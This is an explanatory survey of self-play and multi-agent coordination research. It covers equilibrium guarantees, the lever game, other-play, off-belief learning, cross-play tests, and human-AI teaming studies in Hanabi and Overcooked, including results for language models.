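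It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium self-play finds, or how odd its style looks to people. In Go, an equilibrium player averages at least v with one colour and at least −v with the other, so if it plays each colour half the time, it will at worst break even on average, without knowing anything about its opponent. Similarly, someone who picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability can't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the plan.

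*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes self-play methods that are proven to approach an equilibrium from those that have only performed well in practice. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method from poker research, has a proof that its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Its average regret (how much better the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight) shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds of play. A version that uses a neural network as an approximation loses this guarantee. The support for self-play with search, as in AlphaZero, comes from experiments.

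### Where the guarantee runs out

The best Go programs turned out to be far from equilibrium. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program that learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo into unusual positions where KataGo blundered badly, even though it did not play Go well itself. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

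The usual weak point was a group of stones forming a ring, which novices easily learn to handle. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: extra practice from such positions, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different network design. The first two gave good protection against attacks the program had already faced, but none of the three withstood a newly trained attacker. After the nine rounds, a new attacker won 81 per cent of games, although training it took less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defended program. Giving the program more time to search helped somewhat.

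Because the new network design had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may never lead the program into the positions it misjudges. They inferred this by elimination and did not test it directly, but it fits DeepMind's decision to add exploiters to AlphaStar's league.

A short match against a champion is unlikely to reveal this sort of weakness, because champions mostly play good, normal moves. OpenAI ran a better test when it opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days. The system won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, though opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once. AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable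 it was under repeated play.

The guarantee also depends on having only two players. In one three-player game, each person chooses left or right. If all three match, nobody pays; otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. The game is zero-sum, and "everyone left" and "everyone right" are both equilibria with a value of zero. But a player who has learned "left" will lose 2 when playing with two who have learned "right". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes an exception for games that break down into separate contests between pairs, with payoffs that sum to zero.

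Pluribus, the six-player poker program, therefore had no such guarantee. It trained by self-play and beat professionals anyway, perhaps because the rules of poker forbid players to team up. Self-play may still work without a guarantee, but someone has to test the result against other players. Dota 2 fits the two-player theory if each team counts as one player, which is reasonable when copies of one network control all five heroes on a team, but much less so when a person controls one of them.

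### The lever game

In the three-player example, two conventions each worked on their own but were incompatible. This is the central problem in common-payoff games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. When all ten levers have a reward of 1, the players can only guess, and their average reward is 1/10.

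Now suppose one of the levers is worth 0.9 instead. Every lever is still an equilibrium, because a player whose partner is pulling lever 3 would get nothing by switching to lever 7. Self-play trains a system to get the highest score it can with itself, so the system settles on one of the nine levers worth 1. Which one depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting point. Two systems trained separately will match with probability 1/9, so they average about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time.

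| Lever both systems learned to choose | Score with its own copy | Average score with a separately trained system |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine that pay 1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Hedging doesn't help much. If both players pull the odd lever with probability q and otherwise choose at random among the nine, they average

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This is 0.11 when q is 0, about 0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0.9 when q is 1. The odd lever would be the better choice even if it paid only 0.2. But a self-play method that maximises its own score will never choose it, since 1 is more than 0.9. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, self-play systems earned 1 in training and then failed to coordinate with one another.

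The argument for interchangeability fails here because both players want a high score. In the zero-sum chain, one player's equilibrium choice kept the score from rising above v and the other's kept it from falling below v, so the score had to equal v. With the levers, nothing stops the score from dropping to zero when the players follow different equilibria.

This failure arises when a task has several equally good but incompatible solutions; a shared payoff alone doesn't cause it. If the odd lever's payoff were 1.1 instead of 0.9, self-play would pick it every time and strangers would match perfectly. How often such solutions occur has to be checked task by task, but they are probably common where partners must signal to each other. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, write that the best self-play strategies in cooperative games commonly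 contain arbitrary "handshakes" that outsiders don't share.

### Other-play

Working well with a new partner from the first game, without practice together, is called zero-shot coordination. Hu and colleagues wanted a training method for this that two designers could use separately. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the two players use strategies π¹ and π². Self-play solves

maximise J(π¹, π²).

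This assumes that the partner has made all the same arbitrary choices. A stranger who reasoned equally well might have settled on lever 7 instead of lever 3. To allow for that, Hu and colleagues use the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing of substance. In the lever game, anyone can rename the nine levers that pay 1 in any order, but the odd lever always stays where it is. If φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set Φ of all symmetries, the other-play objective is

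maximise E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with every φ in Φ equally likely.

If the strategy is to pull lever 3, relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine levers, so the strategy scores 1/9 on average. If the strategy is to pull the odd lever, relabelling never changes the partner's choice, so the score is 0.9. The odd lever is therefore the better choice under this objective. Programmers can keep their self-play software and show each player a differently relabelled version of the game. In Hanabi, this means shuffling the names of the colours separately for each player.

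Other-play guarantees that if one designer uses it, the other can't do better by using a different method, and that no other stable pair of methods scores higher. This is much weaker than the minimax guarantee, which keeps a player safe against every opponent, because it holds only when the partner's designer also chose other-play. The method also needs the symmetries as input, and Cui and colleagues point out that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn approximate ones.

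Real levers have positions and colours, and many human players would pull the first one and expect others to do the same. Economists call such obvious choices focal points. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude them by assuming that players share only the description of the game. Two people who both pull the first lever will earn 1, but an other-play system, which pulls the odd lever, will earn nothing with either of them. Hu and colleagues did find in a small test that other-play helped with human partners in Hanabi, but this result did not follow from their theory.

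### Cross-play

The lever game also suggests a way to detect the problem, called cross-play, in which researchers train several systems separately and then pair them with each other. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard calculation. For S systems, the researcher records the score of every pairing in an S × S table. The average along the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of the other S(S − 1) entries is the cross-play score. A large gap between the two means that the systems rely on private conventions. In the lever game, the gap is 0.89 for systems trained by self-play and zero for those trained by other-play.

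In a two-player zero-sum game, this gap is zero for exact equilibrium players because their strategies are interchangeable. Researchers who worked on chess and Go therefore had little reason to measure it. This gives some support to the claim that contests selected certain methods, because the popular games rewarded self-play and hid its main defect as a way of training partners. But the defect was hidden because the games were zero-sum. Matches against human champions contributed little, since researchers who tested chess programs only against other programs would have missed it too.

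Most cross-play tests pair systems trained with the same software from different random starting points. These tests might be too easy, because two companies would write different software. Wolski and colleagues checked this for other-play in Yokai, another cooperative game, by varying technical details of the training. They trained 176 systems in 22 versions and dropped the 11 versions that were weak even in self-play. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, so the usual test seems fair, at least for this method in this game.

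Cross-play can also reveal failures unrelated to conventions. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on language models in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When any of them played a smaller model that tended to defect, both ended up defecting.

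Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy first check on whether a training method might work with people. If systems trained separately by the same method can't coordinate with one another, they are unlikely to coordinate with a human partner. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because people did not learn the game by that method.

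## The card game Hanabi as a test of cooperation

Much of the research on cross-play has used Hanabi, a card game for two to five people who share one score. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a benchmark to follow chess, Go and poker. Most of them worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, as did many of the people behind the champion matches. The team chose Hanabi because players have to consider what their partners are thinking to do well at it.

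### What a hint can mean

Players in Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try together to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card in the stacks, so the maximum is 25.

On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in a partner's hand that match it. Each hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores zero if it loses all three. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, far too few to name both the colour and the number of all 25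 cards it needs to play.

Good players therefore get more out of a hint than its literal content. In a simplified version of an example from Bard and colleagues, Ann holds a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that is useless because another yellow 1 has already been played. If Ben pointed out both 1s, Ann wouldn't know which to play, so he points out her only red card. Taken literally, the hint gives only the card's colour. If Ann can see no other red cards, the card has a 30 per cent chance of being playable, because three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s. But she can also consider why Ben used a hint token on this card. The most likely reason is that she should play it now, and beginners often work this out in their first game.

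Experts go further with a move called the finesse, which uses one hint to get two cards played. Suppose Ben tells a third player, Cal, that one of Cal's cards is a 2. Cal will probably assume that the card fits a stack and play it. Ann can see that it is a red 2 and that nobody has played the red 1. Ben's hint would be a mistake unless Ann held the red 1, so she plays her newest card, where players expect the red 1 to be.

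In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured how much people rely on such inferences. They calculated each played card's chance of failure from only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then compared the average with the actual failure rate. Human pairs on hanab.live, a public website, failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. Their plays failed 5.3 per cent of the time, whereas the card that looked safest on literal grounds would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time on the same turns. The website's regular players publish a shared set of conventions, so casual players probably infer less.

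### Two challenges

Bard and colleagues set two challenges. The first was to score as highly as possible in self-play, which they compared to people agreeing on a strategy beforehand. The second was to play with unknown partners after seeing ten games those partners had played among themselves. They expected self-play to be easier.

In two-player self-play, a learning system called BAD averaged 23.92 points. Another, ACHA, reached 22.73 after about 20 billion turns of practice, slightly below SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that scored 22.99.

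Bard and colleagues then paired ten separately trained versions of ACHA with one another and with a third learning system, Rainbow. Each scored 20 or more when playing with a copy of itself. With other partners their scores fell sharply, in some cases to almost zero, because the versions of ACHA had learned conflicting conventions, the same problem as in the lever game. For example, one used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

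The scoring rule makes the collapse look somewhat worse than it was. In much of the earlier research, a team that ran out of lives kept its points, but Bard and colleagues gave it zero and found this made a considerable difference with unfamiliar partners. Neither ACHA nor Rainbow could learn from the ten sample games, so the test measured how compatible their ways of playing were but not how well a system could adapt.

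Unusually for self-play, Rainbow learned nearly identical strategies in separate training runs, mostly using number hints to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this happened partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left little room for elaborate conventions. Rainbow was the weakest of the three in self-play, scoring 20.64.

### The return to self-play scores

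Most later progress was on the first challenge, self-play. In 2019 SPARTA, a program that searches for improvements on a convention both players already share, averaged 24.61 points in self-play. The maximum score is 25, but some shuffles make it impossible to reach, so this average is close to the limit. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that significant progress had been "primarily confined" to self-play.

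*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 two-player programs with the scores that researchers had reported. All 18 have a self-play score, nine have a cross-play score, and only four have a score with people.

These four also show that a system's self-play score is a poor guide to its score with people. Intentional AI, a rule-based program, had the lowest self-play score of all 18, at 12.6, but averaged 15.0 with people. A learning system called SAD+AUX scored 24.0 in self-play and 21.1 in cross-play, but only 9.2 with people. Other-play, the relabelling method, scored 24.1 in self-play, 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 with people. Siu and colleagues warn that small differences mean little because the test conditions varied, but Intentional AI's 5.8-point lead over SAD+AUX with people is not small.

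Work on a cooperative benchmark therefore moved back towards solo scoring, at least for a while. Matches against champions don't explain this well, because Hanabi had no champion to beat. Bard and colleagues found human performance hard to measure, partly because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so they didn't set a human baseline. Later estimates put ordinary pairs well below the best programs. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for human pairs on hanab.live. By the standard of the chess and Go matches, machines had already won at Hanabi by 2019, but researchers didn't treat the game as finished.

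Time is a better explanation for the use of self-play. The software that Bard and colleagues released can simulate a turn in about a tenth of a millisecond. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, each participant needed between an hour and a half and two and a half hours to play six games, plus a practice game and questionnaires. Self-play is therefore very attractive to a researcher who wants a precise average over thousands of games, whatever the benchmark's purpose.

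The verdict of Dizdarević and colleagues also needs some qualification, because researchers did keep working on the second challenge. Other-play appeared in 2020 and off-belief learning, another method for working with unfamiliar partners, in 2021. Jakob Foerster helped to write the original proposal, the papers on both methods and the 2025 challenge. He knows the field well, but he and his colleagues are also a small group describing a gap that their own work is meant to fill.

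### Off-belief learning

Other-play removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, such as the names of the colours. Off-belief learning removes a broader class by changing how a system interprets its partner's past actions.

In ordinary self-play, a player works out its own hand roughly like this:

P(hand | history) ∝ P(hand) × Πₛ π(aₛ | what the partner saw, given that hand).

Here P(hand) is the chance of a hand given the literal information, aₛ is the partner's action on turn s, and π is the probability that the partner would take that action. Because the partner is a copy, π is the system's own strategy. If that strategy happens to use blue hints to mean "discard your oldest card", its copies will interpret blue hints the same way, which reinforces the convention.

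Off-belief learning replaces π in this calculation with a fixed strategy, π₀. At level 1, as Fukushima and colleagues explain, π₀ picks legal actions at random. A random player is about equally likely to give a particular hint whatever cards are in the hand, so the product has almost no effect and only the hint's literal information remains. The system then learns the best way to play from there, assuming both players will follow the new strategy from then on.

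A level-1 player in Ann's position would give the red card a 30 per cent chance of being playable, and would normally want a second hint, about its number, before risking a life. At level 2, π₀ is the level-1 strategy. If level-1 players tend to give hints about cards that will soon be useful, a level-2 player can infer something from the choice of hint as well as its content. Level 3 assumes a level-2 partner, and so on. Two laboratories that follow this procedure start from the same random player, so they should arrive at similar interpretations without having to agree on any.

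The higher levels seem to make more of these inferences. Fukushima and colleagues compared five levels and found that the gap between predicted and actual failure rates rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The cards that level 5 played had a 24.1 per cent chance of failing on a literal reading, but only about 2.4 per cent failed. Level 1 played cards with a literal risk of 7.8 per cent, and about 6.2 per cent failed.

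Separately trained systems can also play together. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that level 4 averaged 24.17 points with a copy of itself and 23.93 with other versions trained by the same method. The loss was about a quarter of a point, whereas Bard and colleagues had found a near-total collapse. But the conventions that emerge from a chain of reasoning about a random player may differ from those people use.

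### Playing with people

In their 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues asked whether people would do better with a learned partner or a rule-based one. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with the rule-based SmartBot and three with a system trained by other-play, in varying order and without being told which was which. Siu and colleagues expected the learned system to score higher and be more popular because its designers had built it to play with unfamiliar partners.

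The scores did not differ significantly, but participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which partner they liked, trusted and understood more, which understood them better, and which was more reliable and skilful. They were evenly split only on mental workload. Some people found the learned system undemanding because they had given up on cooperating with it. One complained after several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

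Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the learned system, but all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 57 points over three games with the learned system and 28 with SmartBot. The 19 more experienced players were much harsher on the learned system than the ten novices, who rated the two systems about equally. Experts may have expected familiar conventions, but some versions of other-play use colour hints to tell the partner to discard the fifth card.

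With 29 people and scores that varied a lot from game to game, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. It also compared just two programs, so it can't show that people dislike learned partners in general.

The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues was much larger, with 241 participants. Each person played four games with each of two partners from a pool of eight, which included SmartBot, other-play, three levels of off-belief learning and a program that moved at random. The first game with each partner didn't count, and participants received a dollar for every point of their average score. Off-belief learning earned some of the highest ratings for teamwork, which answers the question left open in 2021 by showing that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

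SmartBot and other-play received similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues say this supports the earlier research, but people in the 2021 experiment clearly preferred SmartBot. The different mix of participants might explain the change, since the novices in 2021 also rated the two programs about equally.

The study's main purpose was to find out what predicts the ratings. The correlations below exclude the random program. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

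| Measure | Correlation with people's teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score with versions trained by the same method (learned systems only) | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score with unrelated programs | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's action is tied to the other's response | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 |

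None of these, including the score that the person and the program achieved together, predicts the ratings well. People strongly disliked obvious blunders. Participants could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable, and 43 per cent of their clicks after the program played a card were for cards that the program had enough information to predict would fail.

These correlations are less solid than the number of participants suggests, because each program has only one self-play score and there were only seven programs, excluding the random one. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the rating by nine points out of 35. But none of the seven did this more than about 0.5 per cent of the time when playing with other programs, so the estimate goes well beyond the data.

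A rating also differs from a team score. People may like a partner that helps them little, though in practice they may not use a partner they distrust. Fukushima and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a program's design affects how well people play. They reanalysed more than 2,000 games from an older experiment by Markus Eger and colleagues, in which people played with three rule-based programs assigned at random. Two, including Intentional AI, chose hints by considering how the person would interpret them. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without considering this.

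People took similar literal risks with all three, choosing cards with a 38 to 41 per cent chance of failure. With Outer, 34.4 per cent of the cards failed, against 14.4 per cent with the best of the other two. Two enthusiasts supplied more than half of the human moves, but the advantage over Outer also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same person's games with different partners. No one could have predicted this advantage from Intentional AI's poor self-play score.

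### A test with imitation people

Dizdarević and colleagues designed the 2025 challenge to make tests with human-like partners cheap and repeatable. The partners are human proxies, which are programs trained to act like people. To train them, the researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They began with behavioural cloning, which trains a system to copy recorded human actions.

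Cloning alone produced brittle players. In two-player self-play, the clones lost all their lives in 11 to 18 per cent of games, probably because one odd move could lead them into situations missing from the recordings. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued the training with self-play, but penalised the system for moving away from the clone's choices:

(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × difference from the clone.

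Training minimises this quantity, and a larger λ keeps the proxy closer to recorded human play. The finished two-player proxies lost all their lives in at most 0.1 per cent of games. They predicted a person's exact move 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the clones, so they had become more skilled but somewhat less humanlike.

Entrants can train on 3,079 published games, but the rest of the data and the proxies stay private. Each entrant registers in advance and gets 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. These limits prevent entrants from tuning a system to the proxies, as they could with a fixed program on their own computers.

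The first two-player results were as follows.

| Method | Mean score with the proxies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies with each other (for reference) | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Training to partner a clone made from the published games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play, which trains with a varied group of partners | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
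| Cloning followed by restrained self-play, using the published games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions explained | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Cloning alone, using the published games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning did best, although it used no human games, and came within two points of the proxies' own level. But human data can help if there is enough of it. A partner that Dizdarević and colleagues trained to play with a clone made from the full private collection scored 22.59. Plain self-play did badly on average, but its median score was 14, so it often worked with the proxies to some extent.

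DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in early 2025, chose each move from a written description of the game. Its median score of zero means that it lost all its lives in at least half of its games. The researchers ran only 100 games with it because of the expense. In the three-player version, it came first with a score of 14.62 when the conventions were explained, but the researchers had no off-belief system to test in that version.

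The proxies may not represent people in general. All the recorded games come from a community with shared conventions, and the published ones have higher scores than usual because Dizdarević and colleagues left out games that ended in failure or scored below 13. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports that the published two-player games average 23.45 points, compared with 18.52 in a wider sample from the same site. Dizdarević and colleagues also left experiments with real people to future work, so it is not yet known whether agents that score well with the proxies would score well with people.

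### Language models

The DeepSeek-R1 results are now out of date. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, January 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged roughly 15 to 18 points, below both specialised Hanabi systems and experienced people. DeepSeek-R1 reached 14.2 with a simple prompt. This score isn't comparable with the challenge's much lower figures, because in this study the model played with copies of itself and teams kept their points when they ran out of lives.

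Ramesh and colleagues also ran a cross-play test. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini 11.3, while teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. The models played compatibly enough to avoid the collapse seen in 2019, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same human writing. But the test covered only one pair of models over a few dozen games.

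Training on Hanabi may also improve cooperation elsewhere. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on rated Hanabi moves and then tested it on a game in which ten players try to make their guesses add up to a hidden target without knowing what the others guessed. The model's success rate rose from about 61 per cent to about 72 per cent.

Language models can still fail at much simpler coordination problems. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch on a light without losing any points, or give up 5 points to show the partner the animal. Since the players haven't agreed on what the light means, showing the animal is the sensible choice and guarantees 5 points. In one game, Gemini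 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for "dog". Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the animal far less often than GPT-5.2.

A change of method produced much better results at Hanabi. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, published on 30 November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game. Each model had two hours to write, test and revise its program. It could test the program only by having it play with copies of itself, but its instructions said that the eventual partners would be independently written programs. Some models also received a description of the basic conventions used on hanab.live.

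Chirra and colleagues tested the programs in games with the challenge's human proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow those conventions. Off-belief learning scored 19.70 with the proxies in these tests and 21.04 in the original challenge, so the figures below are best compared with one another rather than with the original results.

| Method | With its own copy | With separately trained versions | With the human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
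|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a bonus for varied moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a program from GPT-6 Astra, given the conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

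The second row shows that cross-play is a limited test. Systems trained this way scored almost as well with one another as with their own copies, but they did worse with the human proxies than any other method in the table. They had avoided private conventions but had not learned human ones. Claude Fable 5.1's program scored lower with its own copy than any of the first three methods, yet it nearly matched off-belief learning with the proxies and did far better with Will-Hanabi.

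Some of this probably comes from the models' training data. The four main models scored 83 to 89 per cent on a quiz about the hanab.live conventions without being given the description, so even the programs written without it could benefit from prior knowledge of the conventions. For working with people, this is arguably an advantage rather than cheating, since human players also rely on shared knowledge.

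The best partner in the table combined both approaches. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play while encouraging it to choose the same moves as the program written by GPT-6 Astra. The network kept nearly all of self-play's strength and scored 21.97 with the bot Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Dizdarević and colleagues had built the human proxies in much the same way. In both cases, self-play made the system stronger, while something drawn from human play determined which conventions it used. This weakens the idea that self-play, which succeeded in zero-sum contests, is of little use for building a cooperative partner. However, Chirra and colleagues tested their network only with other programs and caution against treating the results as evidence of effective coordination with people.

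## The video game Overcooked as a test of working with people

Research on Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together, has involved human players from early on. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the game and ran an experiment that can test the transfer claim. They paired some people with agents that had practised only with other agents, and other people with an agent that had practised with a model imitating human play.

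### Five small kitchens

Each player controls a cook on a small grid. The cook can move in four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Both players can see the whole kitchen, unlike in Hanabi, where players have to tell each other about hidden cards. They have to divide up the work and keep out of each other's way in a limited time.

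| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Can one cook make and serve soup alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tiny space and easily collide | Yes |
| Asymmetric Advantages | The cooks have separate rooms, one better for filling pots and the other for serving | Yes |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks need to go round a narrow loop in the same direction | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and serving counter | No |
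| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them round it | Yes |

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why a partner's mistakes matter more than an opponent's. In the competitive game, a program chooses the move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human opponent replies badly. In the cooperative game, it chooses the move that leads to 8 points if the human partner plays well, but it gets 1 when the partner doesn't. Assuming that people play perfectly can therefore lead to a lower score than predicted in the cooperative game, but not in the competitive one.

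### Practice with an imitation person

To make the imitation person, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in each kitchen and kept 12 to 17 long games per kitchen. They split these into two sets and trained a model on each by behavioural cloning. One model served as a training partner and the other as the human proxy for testing, so no agent was tested with the partner it had trained with.

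Self-play looks for the strategy π that maximises J(π, π), the average score with a copy. Carroll and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to

maximise J(π, clone).

The result is a best response, the strategy that scores highest with one particular partner. In four of the five kitchens, training had to start with self-play and shift gradually to the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook well and left the work to it.

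In simulation, the self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy, and they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a clone did far better with the proxy, though not as well as one trained with the proxy itself.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people and assigned each person one of three agents: the clone-trained agent, a self-play agent, or an agent from a small population that had trained together. Everyone played in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the rest.

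It did well in Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where its teams outscored pairs of people. From the other starting position, it had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. Its advantage was smaller in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, probably because the clones imitated people badly there.

Overall, the advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in others people had ignored the cooking and experimented with the agent, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

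The advantage was also smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy couldn't do. In Coordination Ring, for example, a self-play agent usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one.

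The clone played more erratically than a self-play agent, so practice with it may have helped by preparing the agent for more situations, rather than because the clone resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population training should also prepare an agent for more situations and didn't help much. But they wanted to see what would happen if a single agent trained in many different kitchens.

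### Many partners and no human data

Strouse's group at DeepMind dropped the imitation person altogether. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play, which works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting points. They settle on different conventions, such as which way to go round the ring.
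2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one that earns about half the final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners, from novices to experts, without any extra training.
3. Freeze all 96 so that they can't change.
4. Train a new agent, giving it a partner from this pool at random in each game. Because the partners can't adapt to the new agent, it has to adapt to them.

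When Strouse and colleagues added unfinished versions of the partners to the new agent's training, the average number of soups its team delivered per game with a human proxy rose from 4.7 to 10.6. Using 128 starting agents instead of 32 raised the average only to 10.8.

In the experiment with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams delivered significantly more soup with the fictitious co-play agent than with a self-play, population-trained or clone-trained agent (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047). The clones had learned from 12,000 time steps of human play per kitchen, down from 18,000 in the 2019 experiment, but Strouse and colleagues noticed no drop in their performance.

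The fictitious co-play agent was noticeably more flexible than the other agents. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot only 55.5 per cent of the time, much like the human players, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. One participant noticed that some partners moved around people and others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

Both experiments support the transfer claim, since agents trained by plain self-play were worse partners for people than agents trained for the purpose. But fictitious co-play counts against a strong version of the steering claim. Its training partners all came from self-play, and Strouse and colleagues took inspiration from competitive systems such as AlphaStar, which also used past versions of agents in training. A technique that had helped to win contests therefore produced a better teammate when it was used differently,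 without human data. It isn't a general solution, however, since it did much worse than off-belief learning when paired with the human proxies in Hanabi.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

These agents had trained in the same kitchens where people later played with them. Kunal Jha and colleagues (2025) instead trained a self-play agent across many computer-generated kitchens, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that this could prepare an agent for human partners even though it had practised only with itself. They then combined varied kitchens with varied training partners.

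Let S(π, ρ; m) be the average score when agent π works with partner ρ in kitchen m. The three methods maximise different averages:

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | S(π, ρ; m), averaged over many partners ρ in familiar kitchens |
| Self-play in varied kitchens | S(π, π; m), averaged over many kitchens m |
| Combined method | S(π, ρ; m), averaged over many partners and many kitchens |

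For the combined method, Zhang and colleagues trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens and kept an early, middle and late version of each. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next time step, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Without this task, the agent scored clearly lower with unfamiliar partners.

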